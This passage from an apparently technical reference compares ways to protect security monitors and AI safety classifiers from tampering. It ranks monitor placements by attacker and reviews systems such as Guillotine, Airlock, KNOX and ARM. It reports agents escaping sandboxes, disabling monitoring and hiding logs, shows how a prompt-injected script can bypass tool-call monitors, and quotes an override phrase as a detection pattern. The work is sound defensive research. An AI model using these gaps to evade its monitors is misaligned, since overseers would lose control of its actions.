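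A system with little privileged code of its own can also depend on large outside components. Qubes OS, a desktop system, uses Xen to keep applications, network hardware and USB devices in separate virtual machines. In *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, De Gregorio (2026) classified the 109 security bulletins that the project published from 2011 to August 2025 and traced 87 of them (79.8%) to Xen, the processor or other outside components. The Qubes developers could not have prevented most of these flaws by improving their own code.

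Flaw counts have become even harder to compare than line counts. Since February 2024, the Linux developers have assigned their own CVE numbers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the team is deliberately overcautious and many of its CVEs are irrelevant to any given machine. The team assigned about 3,375 in its first months and withdrew around a hundred after objections, according to heise online's *Linux*. Critics, including some kernel developers, thought many of the rest did not describe real vulnerabilities. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, later announced the team's 10,000th CVE. That is about eleven times the number Jain and colleagues found over eight years, but much of the increase comes from the change in policy.

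AI tools have since pushed the count up again. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per Linux release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2, and that AI tools found most of the recent ones. Many are low-priority flaws in old or obscure drivers, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Xen has had a similar burst of advisories. Xen Project's *xen-announce* (2026) had reached number 488 in mid-April 2026, and its *xen-users Mail Thread Index* (2026) runs to number 508 in July. Xen therefore issued about 20 advisories in three months, compared with an average of about eight per quarter since 2011.

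The count can rise because there are more bugs, more people looking for them or a new rule about what to publish, so a rise doesn't by itself show that Xen or Linux suddenly got worse. The count also depends on which flaws are included. De Gregorio reports that only 113 of 464 Xen advisories affected Qubes, whose developers leave out flaws that can only crash the machine. A hosting company would probably include those.

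A count of zero published CVEs can be the least informative. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that isolate code written by AI agents. One of them, microsandbox, depends on libkrun, a small virtual machine program with no published CVEs. The paper leaves libkrun out of its ranking by CVE history because libkrun also has no academic study and no public programme of fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input). Anderson's objection to break-in tests applies here too.

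### Windows virtualization-based security

The secure kernel on most Windows 11 machines is part of virtualization-based security, or VBS, which divides a Windows installation into two virtual trust levels. Ordinary Windows, with its kernel, drivers and applications, runs at level 0. The secure kernel and a few small isolated programs run at level 1. Code at level 1 can restrict what level 0 does with memory, and level 0 cannot read or change memory that level 1 has reserved. The secure kernel loads no third-party drivers, so the intruder cannot load the flawed driver into it.

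Microsoft uses this for features such as memory integrity and Credential Guard. Memory integrity moves the check on kernel code to level 1. A page of kernel memory becomes executable only after the code on it passes that check, and an executable page is never writable, the rule SecVisor enforced in 2007. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets, such as password hashes for a company network, in an isolated process at level 1. The ordinary login process can send that process requests to use a secret but cannot read the secret.

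According to Microsoft's documentation, Credential Guard does not stop a keylogger from recording a password as the user types it, and malware can still use the privileges of whoever is logged in. Memory integrity checks whether a driver is genuine, so a genuine driver with a vulnerability can still pass. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of known vulnerable drivers but warns that it may not cover all of them. Microsoft treats the line between the two trust levels as a security boundary, but not the line between an administrator and the ordinary kernel.

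The ransomware gangs' EDR killers can therefore work on a computer with VBS switched on. Antivirus programs still run mostly at level 0, where a flawed driver that is not on the blocklist can end their processes. VBS protects what Microsoft has moved to level 1, and moving a whole antivirus engine there would bring the engine's bugs into the trusted level.

Android's protected KVM, or pKVM, places a small part of KVM beneath the phone's main Linux kernel to keep that kernel out of the memory of protected virtual machines. A monitor in one of these machines would be safe from tampering by the main kernel. But that kernel still decides when each virtual machine runs, so an attacker who controls it could stop the monitor. pKVM guarantees secrecy and integrity but not availability. A monitor that has to block actions needs all three, though it can do without availability if the actions wait whenever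 the monitor stops. In August 2025 Google announced that pKVM had earned SESIP Level 5, a certification that requires an outside laboratory to test a product's resistance to highly skilled attackers.

### Escapes from the hypervisor

In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws in its virtualization products that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with administrator rights inside a guest could combine the flaws to take control of the host. Broadcom offered no workaround, so customers had to install the update. Sharif and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, and in this case the boundary between guest and host failed to contain it.

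A recent flaw in Xen affected the mechanism that separates a guest from a monitor. On newer Intel processors, a hardware feature called extended page tables (EPT) does the work of the hypervisor's shadow tables. Xen Project's *Use after free of paging structures in EPT* describes how out-of-date entries could leave a guest with access to memory it did not own. This could lead to privilege escalation, which might let the guest read or alter a protected monitor.

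Some flaws come from fixes for earlier ones. According to Xen Project's *x86*, a 2026 advisory, any version of Xen with the fix for advisory 438 has a flaw that certain guests could use to gain privilege. Xen Project's *grant table v2 race in status page mapping* describes a gap that two earlier fixes left open. Patching promptly is still the right policy, but it removes only the flaws that people have found and fixed correctly.

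The Xen developers have also withdrawn support from risky parts of the system. They announced in a July 2026 advisory that they had deprecated shadow paging on x86 processors. SIM's design depends on shadow page tables, so anyone rebuilding it on current Xen would have to adapt it to the newer hardware. In another advisory that month, the developers limited support for pygrub, which helps guests start, to a mode with reduced privileges.

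### Rollback to older components

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that an attacker with administrator rights could make Windows replace current components with older, vulnerable ones while still reporting that it was up to date. The components included the hypervisor, the secure kernel and the isolated process that Credential Guard uses. The older files were genuine Microsoft files with valid signatures, so a signature check alone would not reject them. The vulnerable-driver method exploits the same weakness.

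Microsoft treated the rollback of VBS components as a vulnerability. It issued updates and gave administrators an optional policy that blocks outdated VBS files from loading. A general solution needs a record of the oldest acceptable version, stored where an administrator of the ordinary system cannot change it. This record also makes it harder to return to an old version for legitimate reasons, such as a failed update.

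Sometimes an attacker does not need to roll anything back, because the software is already out of date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the default version of Firecracker, the virtual machine software used by the AI sandbox e2b, had not changed for 399 days for people who host e2b themselves. Another product, arrakis, had last updated its virtual machine software in February 2025, more than 15 months before their study. The developers of these components usually had a fix ready by the time they disclosed a flaw, so most of the delay came from the products that used the components.

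### Flaws in the processor

Even a perfect hypervisor could fail on a faulty processor, and its developers can only work around flaws in the hardware. Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory 490 v1 (CVE-2025-54518)* (2026) relays AMD's warning that some of its processors can execute instructions at a higher privilege than they should. Code in a guest could gain the privilege of the host, whichever version of Xen was running. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper privilege management in Xen* (2026) lists only processors based on AMD's Zen 2 design as affected. Cybersecurity Help knew of no public exploit when it published the entry in May, and security updates are available.

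Side channels are much more common. Many come from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. A wrong guess can leave traces of data that the program was not allowed to read. De Gregorio found that 23 of the 109 Qubes bulletins concerned speculative execution or closely related processor behaviour. Wong (2026) reports in *XSAs released on 2026-04-17* that "Floating Point Divider State Sampling", a flaw covered by the newer Xen advisory 488, also affected Qubes.

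The VMScape attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich reported in September 2025, is closer to a protected monitor's situation. An attacker who controlled a guest on an affected AMD or Intel processor could read secrets, such as a disk encryption key, from the host program that manages the virtual machine. Linux developers added a software fix that clears some of the processor's stored predictions before that program runs. VMScape let the attacker read memory but not alter it, so a monitor's code would have stayed intact, although an attacker could use a stolen key to get around other defences.

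### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

A hypervisor offers no protection from whoever runs it. A cloud customer who does not want to trust the cloud company can use a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-protected area. The rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded, so the customer can check this remotely. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main examples on servers.

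The cloud company still has physical access to the machine, and several research groups have shown that such access can break attestation. The BadRAM attack of December 2024 required about $10 of equipment and access to a server's memory modules. It could defeat SEV-SNP's attestation, so that a machine an attacker had tampered with still appeared genuine. AMD responded with firmware updates. In October 2025, TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that a distant customer cannot distinguish from a true one.

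Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Both attacks required someone to handle the hardware, so a remote ransomware gang could not use them. That makes the limit reasonable for a company guarding its own servers against remote intruders. It is much less reassuring for a customer who bought the feature to avoid trusting the server's owner, or for anyone who relies on an attested classifier that its operator might want to alter.

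### What formal verification proves

Unlike SecVisor's developers, the developers of seL4 formally verified their code. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and most other services to separate programs, and it can also serve as a hypervisor. Its developers wrote a mathematical description of what the kernel should do, then used a computer to check a proof that the kernel's C code always matches it. For some processors, they extended the proof to the compiled program so that a compiler bug could not invalidate it.

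If the proof's assumptions hold, no input from any program can make the verified code overrun a buffer or depart from its specification in any other way. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot read or change another's data without permission. Anderson asked for this kind of assurance.

The proof replaces only the first of the five assumptions at the start of this section, that the hypervisor is correct. seL4's developers still assume that the hardware works and the boot code is correct. They also assume that devices cannot write to arbitrary memory, either because an IOMMU restricts them or because their drivers are trustworthy. The standard proofs do not cover timing side channels or a few short pieces of assembly code. If an administrator gives a program permission to write to the monitor's memory, seL4 will allow it to do so.

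Verification also takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4's 9,000 lines of code took about ten person-years, and verifying the 6,500 lines of another kernel, CertiKOS, took three. At those rates, SecVisor's 1,739 lines would take one or two person-years. KVM and the Linux code it depends on come to more than 2 million lines, which would take roughly 900 to 2,200 person-years, if the method worked at that scale. Almost all the virtual machines in use today therefore run on hypervisors that nobody has fully verified.

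A verified kernel's proof does not cover the code of a monitor running on it. An antivirus engine, for example, has to read files that attackers have written, so a bug in the way it reads them could let an attacker take it over from inside its protected memory. The kernel could stop the attacker from going any further, but the attacker would control the monitor's answers.

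## The view that a safety classifier can have the same protection

A safety classifier consists of a program and a large file of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to score text. A hypervisor can isolate both, just as it can isolate an antivirus engine.

In some ways a classifier is easier to protect. Its weights don't change between requests, so the hypervisor can make them read-only, and anyone who knows the correct hash can verify them. Its input usually arrives as a message, such as a prompt or a tool call, whereas a monitor in a separate virtual machine has to search the guest's memory for the facts it needs.

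### Who might tamper with the classifier

A chatbot's customer can only send text, and a model without tools can only return text. At each step of a reply, the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. If that software passes the reply to a classifier in another process, the classifier receives only a string of characters. The string can't change the classifier because it isn't an instruction that writes to the classifier's memory.

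The exception is a bug in the software that reads the text, such as the code that splits it into tokens. A crafted string might exploit the bug and take over the classifier's process. A hypervisor would not prevent this, because the classifier has to read the string wherever it runs. People who only send text may still mislead the classifier, but an ordinary separate process is as effective as a hypervisor at stopping them from altering it.

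An agent with a command line is more dangerous because its output can run as code. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from virtual machines and from containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's kernel but see only part of the machine. It also cites audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs to hide what they had done. It therefore assumes that an agent can take over the kernel of its own virtual machine, as Sharif and colleagues assumed a rootkit could.

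The operator of the host, or an intruder with the operator's passwords, could replace the classifier's weights and restart the service, or reconfigure the hypervisor, without having to escape from a virtual machine. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system designed with this problem in mind. It is meant for regulators, who may have to check a company's model without taking the company's word for what it did.

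A hypervisor can protect a safety classifier from the agent but not from the operator. Protecting it from the operator requires a trusted execution environment or a machine that somebody else runs.

### Six places to put a monitor

The following ranking is original to this reference. It orders the monitor's placements from weakest to strongest by who could still alter it, and assumes an agent that can run code.

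1. A rule in the prompt. The developer tells the model, for example, never to delete files without asking. Anyone whose text reaches the model can try to override the rule, including the author of a web page that the agent reads.
2. A library in the agent's process. Any code in that process can change it, as Son's three bypasses show.
3. A separate process. The agent's code cannot write to the classifier's memory directly. But if both run under the same user account, the agent can usually stop the classifier or replace its files, and an agent with administrator rights can do so under any account.
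4. The kernel. Administrator rights may no longer be enough by themselves, but anyone who can load a driver or exploit a kernel flaw can alter the monitor.
5. A hypervisor or separate processor cores. Taking over the agent's kernel no longer helps. The agent would have to break through the hypervisor, and the operator can still change it.
6. A separate machine. The agent can reach the monitor only over a network. The people who administer that machine can alter the monitor, and so can anyone who steals their passwords or tampers with their software updates.

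A badly run system can give less protection than its rank suggests. For example, a separate machine offers little protection if its administrator password is in a file that the agent can read.

Developers can also protect a monitor better without moving it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor, a program that acts as a container's kernel and intercepts all of its system calls. An agent would have to get past gVisor before it could attack a classifier in another process through the host's kernel. gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. However, Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's own network code.

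*Governable AI* (2025) gives an example of protection in the kernel. Its monitor controls an actuator, a device that acts on the physical world, and a small program in the Linux kernel lets only the monitor open the actuator's port. In a test, a process named "malicious_ai" got an error when it tried to open the port. The restriction applies even to processes with root privileges, the highest a Linux user can have. But an administrator installed the restriction with a single command, and a process with the same rights could presumably remove it.

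None of this affects the operator, who already controls the kernel and the hypervisor. KNOX guards against the operator by running the agent and its monitor inside a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough for a whole operating system. Duddu and colleagues built a prototype with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that can also protect its memory from the host. The monitor uses exact rules for most checks, such as whether a tool call matches the plan made before the agent read any untrusted material. It uses a language model to check compliance with privacy law, so part of the monitor is a learned classifier. The attested record includes a hash of each model's weights, so a regulator can check that the company used the classifier it claimed. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

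However, the agent and the monitor in KNOX run in the same virtual machine and share its kernel. An agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel could alter the monitor, even though the host could not. To make this harder, Duddu and colleagues limit the system calls, files and resources that the agent's process can use. The hardware's attestation covers the kernel as it was at launch but does not directly show that these limits were in force. Duddu and colleagues leave direct attestation of the limits to future work.

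### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor to contain a model that is trying to escape and might work out how by studying the machine it runs on. An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests. It leaves traces in the caches and other parts of each core, which a guest can sometimes use to learn what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine would remove most of this sharing by giving the model and the hypervisor separate cores.

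The model's code and the hypervisor run on separate, dedicated cores. Each group of cores has its own memory and caches, and no bus (the wiring that carries data between a processor and memory) connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The model therefore could not reach that memory whatever its page tables contained, whereas SIM's protection depended on the page tables being correct.

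A hypervisor core has almost unlimited access to a model core. It can pause the model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or switch it off. It can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable code or change existing code, much as SecVisor did for a kernel. Mickens and colleagues intend this lock to stop a model from improving itself by rewriting its own program.

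A model core cannot operate a network card, a disk or even a GPU directly. To use one, it goes through a port:

1. The model core writes a request to an area of memory that both groups of cores can reach.
2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so the model cannot swamp the hypervisor with interrupts.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
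4. The hypervisor core writes the result to the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

The hypervisor grants each port for one device and can log or change anything that passes through it. GPUs do most of the computation in a large model, so sending every GPU request through a port could slow the model considerably. Mickens and colleagues do not estimate the slowdown.

Before an administrator loads a model, the control console requires attestation that the chips are genuine Guillotine hardware running a valid hypervisor. The hardware also has to resist tampering and show signs of any attempt, since a model might persuade a technician to modify it. Inspectors would check for added or altered hardware. When a Guillotine machine connects to another computer, its certificate identifies it as running a potentially dangerous model. Guillotine machines reject connections from one another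 so that the models inside cannot cooperate to improve themselves.

If something goes wrong, the administrators or the hypervisor can move the model to a stricter isolation level:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can use its ports under normal monitoring |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them |
| Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them |
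| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The machinery damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and the equipment around it |

Seven administrators share the control console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, so a model that had manipulated two or three of them could not free itself. The hypervisor can tighten isolation without their approval but cannot relax it. The hypervisor cores and the console also exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so Guillotine fails closed, as Livewire does.

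A misbehaviour detector, which receives observations about the model and returns a verdict, can also trigger tighter isolation. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box. It could check prompts and replies, or read the model's activations and interrupt a computation that looked dangerous. They say the best choice depends on the model.

The detector is part of Guillotine's trusted computing base, and it is the weakest point of the design. Mickens and colleagues want a formally verified hypervisor, and they cite seL4 as evidence that one is possible. But the seL4 proof shows that code matches a specification, and nobody has a specification of "misbehaviour" for a detector to match. If the detector classified a dangerous model as harmless, the model could stay at the standard isolation level even with every core, bus and port working perfectly. Mickens and colleagues also justify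 Guillotine partly by arguing that methods for explaining what a model is doing are fragile, which is a reason to doubt a detector that depends on them.

Guillotine is a design proposal without a prototype or measurements, and nobody appears to have published an implementation since. The original paper requires custom hardware, because ordinary processors do not separate model cores from hypervisor cores in the way the design needs. Son instead describes Guillotine as a system for commodity processors that might later get custom chips.

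### Airlock

Airlock is less ambitious than Guillotine but has a prototype. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor controls which files and network addresses the agent may use, and it holds the real passwords and access keys, while the agent gets fake ones. An agent that takes over its own kernel still cannot write to the supervisor's memory, and neither can the host. Abdollahi and colleagues contrast this with a supervisor that shares the agent's confidential virtual machine, as KNOX's monitor does. A supervisor placed there is safe from the host but exposed to the agent.

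The two virtual machines communicate through memory that no other software can read. Trusted firmware, which runs below both of them, sets up this memory and prevents the agent's machine from sharing any memory with the host. The host still provides resources and decides when each machine runs, so it can stop the supervisor, but it cannot change the supervisor's answers.

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for Arm's confidential computing hardware, which no commercial processor supported when they wrote. They tested Airlock's functions on an emulator and its speed on a small Radxa board that imitated the missing hardware in software. Their new way of signalling between the two machines cut the round-trip time from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. Short messages also travelled faster than over an ordinary connection within one virtual machine, but the connection carried 51% to 70% less data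 per second. Tool calls are usually short, so the lower capacity would matter more for large downloads than for safety checks.

The supervisor enforces fixed rules and does not contain a learned classifier. A classifier could run in the same virtual machine, though a large one would also need a protected GPU, as in KNOX. The trusted computing base would then include the classifier as well as the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's whole Linux kernel.

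### A learned check in the kernel

Governed MCP runs a learned check on an agent's tool calls inside the kernel. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard format for calling tools. Son built the system into Anima OS, an experimental operating system of about 286,000 lines. Agents run there as WebAssembly programs, which can use only their own memory and the functions their host provides. An agent therefore cannot address the kernel's memory, and it can call a tool only through a function that starts the check.

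Each call then goes through six stages. The kernel checks the call's format, whether the agent is trusted enough to use the tool, and whether the agent has made too many calls. It then searches the arguments for known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Next, a language model judges whether the action is dangerous. The last stage applies 12 fixed rules, such as one against reading the file that stores password hashes. The kernel records every decision in a log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes to an entry can be detected.

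In the fifth stage, the kernel prompts the model to judge whether the action is dangerous. It reads the model's scores for "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next token and converts the difference into a confidence level, without waiting for a written answer. If the answer is "Dangerous" with confidence above 0.90, the kernel blocks the call. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call but records a warning. If the model is unavailable, the kernel blocks every call, so this system also fails closed.

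On Son's test set of 101 tool calls, the full system blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones, but only 10 without its learned model. Son wrote and labelled the test set, so the exact figures may not hold for other people's agents. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a monitor for tool calls needs a learned model inside the protected area, which makes that area much harder to analyse.

The stages without a model take 11.3 microseconds in total. With the models running as ordinary programs outside the kernel, Son reports 332 to 556 milliseconds for the learned stage, depending on the model, and 851 to 1,142 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 on the same computer. The one published time for the check inside Anima OS is about 2.6 seconds, on a different set of prompts, so the kernel version has not yet matched the speed that makes the method attractive. Son attributes the longer time to the kernel's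 software, which processes a prompt one token at a time.

The protection is also weaker than the word "kernel" suggests. Son assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and that the compiler turns WebAssembly into machine code correctly. The kernel alone has about 194,000 lines of code, probably more than the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to analyse completely.

Anima OS loads the model from a file on disk without checking a signature or hash. Replacing that file before the machine starts would be easier than attacking the kernel and could change every later verdict. SIM also depended on a clean start. Son plans to add a check on the file, which is a standard fix.

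The judge is also not independent of the agent, because Anima OS uses the same loaded model for both. The kernel saves the state of the agent's conversation before each check and restores it afterwards. Sharing the model saves memory, but anyone who tampers with the agent's model also tampers with the judge.

### A hypervisor around a neural controller

Robotics engineers have already put a hypervisor between a neural network and its monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses the Simplex architecture, a design that predates modern AI. A Simplex system has a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller known to be safe, and a safety monitor that switches from the capable controller to the simple one when the system nears an unsafe state.

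In their version, the neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, the monitor and the simple controller run in another, and a hypervisor called CLARE separates the two. The monitor's virtual machine also operates the motors, so the neural network can only send suggestions. If the network crashes, or an intruder takes over its Linux system, the monitor can ignore whatever that system sends.

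Nesti and colleagues first tried this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright by swinging the arm it hangs from. The state of the system, x, consists of two angles and the speeds at which they are changing. The monitor computes

xᵀPx

where P is a fixed matrix. The result is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and rises as it gets closer to falling. They chose P so that whenever the result is below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover. When the result reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and it keeps control until the result falls below 0.1, which prevents constant switching.

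The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, and the formula takes less than 0.4 microseconds. A full cycle, in which the monitor's side sends the state to the neural network and gets a command back, took at most 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, just under the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor can switch to the simple controller whenever the network misses this limit. In a test, someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the neural network began to lose control, and the simple controller brought the pendulum back under control.

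Their second machine was a small wheeled rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used a laser sensor to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As these got closer, it limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and stopped it when they were very close. After a stop, a person had to approve before the neural network could drive again. When a cardboard box landed in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

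Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the speeds that the neural network requested. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision. The researchers concede that this simulation "might not be a proper cyber-attack". It showed that the monitor can handle bad commands from a compromised controller, but did not test whether an attacker in the Linux system could get through CLARE to the monitor.

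This system has the best evidence in this section that a protected monitor works in practice, but its monitors are a short formula in one case and a set of distance limits in the other, rather than classifiers. Designing even these took some judgement. For full safety, the pendulum's monitor should predict the next state before it accepts a command, because one bad command could take the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save time and because the problem never arose in their experiments.

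A language model has no equivalent of xᵀPx. Nobody can write a formula for how close a conversation is to causing harm, so developers train classifiers. The rest of the design carries over more easily. A developer could put the classifier in the only virtual machine with access to the tools. When the classifier detects a problem, it could switch to a simpler fallback, such as a weaker model, a fixed refusal or a human.

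### Isolation and entry points for a classifier

SIM's requirements are one way to test whether a classifier can have the same protection. Sharif and colleagues wrote them for a monitor that checks kernel events, but S1 (isolation) and S2 (fixed entry points) apply to a classifier with little change.

S1 has to cover everything that determines the verdict, which means the program's code, the weights, the instructions in the classifier's prompt and the threshold at which a score counts as harmful. An attacker who raised Son's blocking threshold from 0.90 to 1 would stop the model from ever blocking a call, without changing any weights. When the weights are in a GPU's memory, the hypervisor also has to control access to the GPU, because the main processor's page tables don't cover it.

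S2 requires that an attacker cannot start the classifier partway through, for example after the step that prepares the text. Code in the same process can call any function, so a classifier that runs as a library cannot meet this requirement. A classifier in another process or machine receives requests through a single channel, and its own code determines where it starts. Airlock is stricter because its supervisor accepts no connections from the agent's virtual machine and opens every connection itself. S2 does not restrict what a request contains, so text that reads like an instruction to the classifier can still arrive through the proper channel.

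In all six placements, S1 and S2 either both hold or both fail. The table shows which adversaries each placement can withstand, assuming the software enforcing the boundary has no exploitable flaw.

| Placement | User who only sends text | Agent that runs code | Agent that controls its kernel | Operator of the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Library in the agent's process | Yes | No | No | No |
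| Separate process | Yes | Yes, under a different user account | No | No |
| Kernel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hypervisor or separate cores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a trusted execution environment |
| Separate machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone else runs it, or with a trusted execution environment |

Only the last two placements withstand an attacker with kernel privilege, which SIM was also designed to do. Once it checks the model file, Governed MCP meets S1 and S2 against an agent confined to WebAssembly, but not against an attacker with kernel privilege. Airlock meets both by design, and Guillotine would too if someone built it. The view is therefore right about isolation and entry points, and a company that runs its classifier on a well-maintained separate machine may already have stronger protection than SIM gave its monitor.

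S3 (matching hooks and handlers) and S4 (unalterable behaviour) are harder to carry over. For S3, SIM had hooks at known points in the kernel, but an agent may have ways to act that no one has hooked. In Anima OS, six of the system calls that reach real resources still bypass Son's check. For S4, a classifier can run exactly the code its developer intended, but every number it computes depends on text that the attacker may have written.

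## Whether every action passes through the monitor

SIM's requirement S3 is that a handler runs if and only if its hook fires. It doesn't require the hooks to be in the right places, and this gap matters more for agents than it did for kernels. Sharif and colleagues could hook the system call that Windows always makes before it starts a program, but an agent's developer has no equivalent call to hook. If the developer puts a safety classifier on the email tool, the agent may still send an email from a script, and the classifier would not receive that email even if it ran on a separate machine that nobody could tamper with.

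Write k₁ to kₙ for the hooks and h₁ to hₙ for their handlers. An agent's monitor then needs three things:

- Every action that the policy covers reaches some hook kᵢ.
- Whenever kᵢ fires, hᵢ runs before the action takes effect.
- hᵢ runs only when kᵢ has fired, and it judges the action that actually follows.

The top two together make up complete mediation. The last one is the "only if" half of S3. A classifier can violate it by relying on the agent's own account: if the agent claims to have run a command that it never ran, the classifier judges an event that did not happen. An agent that can call the classifier at will can also try out different wordings before it acts.

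### One task and four monitors

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a software project. The agent reads a web page of instructions and runs a script that the page recommends. The script writes a file to the project folder, then emails the developer's access key to a stranger.

The table compares what four monitors would receive. A text filter reads everything that enters or leaves the model. A tool-call proxy relays calls between the agent and its tools. A kernel monitor records system calls on the agent's machine, and a network gateway carries all of that machine's traffic.

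| Step | Text filter | Tool-call proxy | Kernel monitor | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the page | The page's text | The request and the page | A network connection | The request and the page, if it can decrypt them |
| Agent runs the script | The command | The command | The new process and any that it starts | Nothing |
| Script writes the file | Nothing | Nothing | The write | Nothing |
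| Script sends the email | Nothing | Nothing | A network connection | The email, if it can decrypt it |

If the agent had used its own file and email tools for the last two steps, the text filter and the proxy would have received both. Their coverage therefore depends on the agent's route, which the web page's author can influence. If the agent had written the script itself, the filter and the proxy would have received the code, but they would have had to predict its effects.

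*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division. Defences that inspect a tool's parameters cannot control child processes that the tool starts, and defences that check system calls cannot recognise a malicious instruction in a tool's reply, because the reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule.

A kernel monitor can also follow effects that outlast the agent's session. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, to mark the agent's process. A new process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks any ordinary file it writes, and an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked too. If a file the agent's script wrote makes an unrelated program misbehave the next day, the marks lead back to the agent.

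In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of events that ran from one process to another through a file. This chain was missing from the application's own trace. The monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. But it follows only processes and ordinary files, so it would miss the email. It also records actions without blocking them and assumes that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. A kernel monitor of this kind and a gateway that decrypts traffic would together record all four steps of the example.

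### ARM, a proxy for tool calls

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a tool-call proxy that runs in a separate process from the model. ARM forwards a call only if it passes four layers of fixed rules. These check for things like protected file paths and known password formats, trace where the call's inputs came from, limit the length of free-text fields, and apply the operator's own restrictions. The prototype is about 910 lines of Python, uses no language model, and takes less than a millisecond per check.

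Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. Its size makes the claim that it is small enough to verify plausible. The claim that it is tamper-proof is weaker, because a separate process gives limited protection from an agent that runs code, and Chinaei assumes that the attacker cannot modify ARM.

The claim of complete mediation holds only if the operator makes ARM the only route from the agent to its tools. Chinaei calls this "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". Chinaei also assumes that the agent acts on the world only through tool calls, which is harder to ensure when a tool runs code. ARM would check the call that starts a script, but the script's own file writes and emails would bypass ARM unless something else blocked every other route.

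ARM covers a channel that most monitors ignore, the refusal itself. Suppose a hijacked agent asks to read a protected password file and ARM refuses. The agent receives no data from the file, but a "permission denied" error reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. ARM therefore records each refusal, links the next tool call to it, and blocks that call. Chinaei concedes that an attacker who spreads the leak over several later steps might still succeed. ARM also blocks a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal. Taken literally, the published rule would then block the next call too, because blocking the harmless call counts as another refusal.

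Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. ARM blocked all three, and a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Every attack went through the proxy, so the test supports ARM's rules but provides no evidence about whether every action passes through it.

### Kairos, a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) objects to monitors that cover only an agent's declared tools, because complete mediation then becomes an assumption about the deployment. Its monitor, Kairos, is at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. The machine has three connections to the outside: the project folder, the network, and the terminal where the agent receives its task and sends its replies. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all produce the same kinds of file and network operations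 at this edge. In the example, Kairos would receive the page request, the file write and the email, whichever program produced them. It would receive nothing when the script starts, because starting it has no effect outside the machine.

This position also helps with the "only if" half of S3. Kairos checks the actual file change or network request and then releases or discards it, so the agent cannot show the monitor one request and send another.

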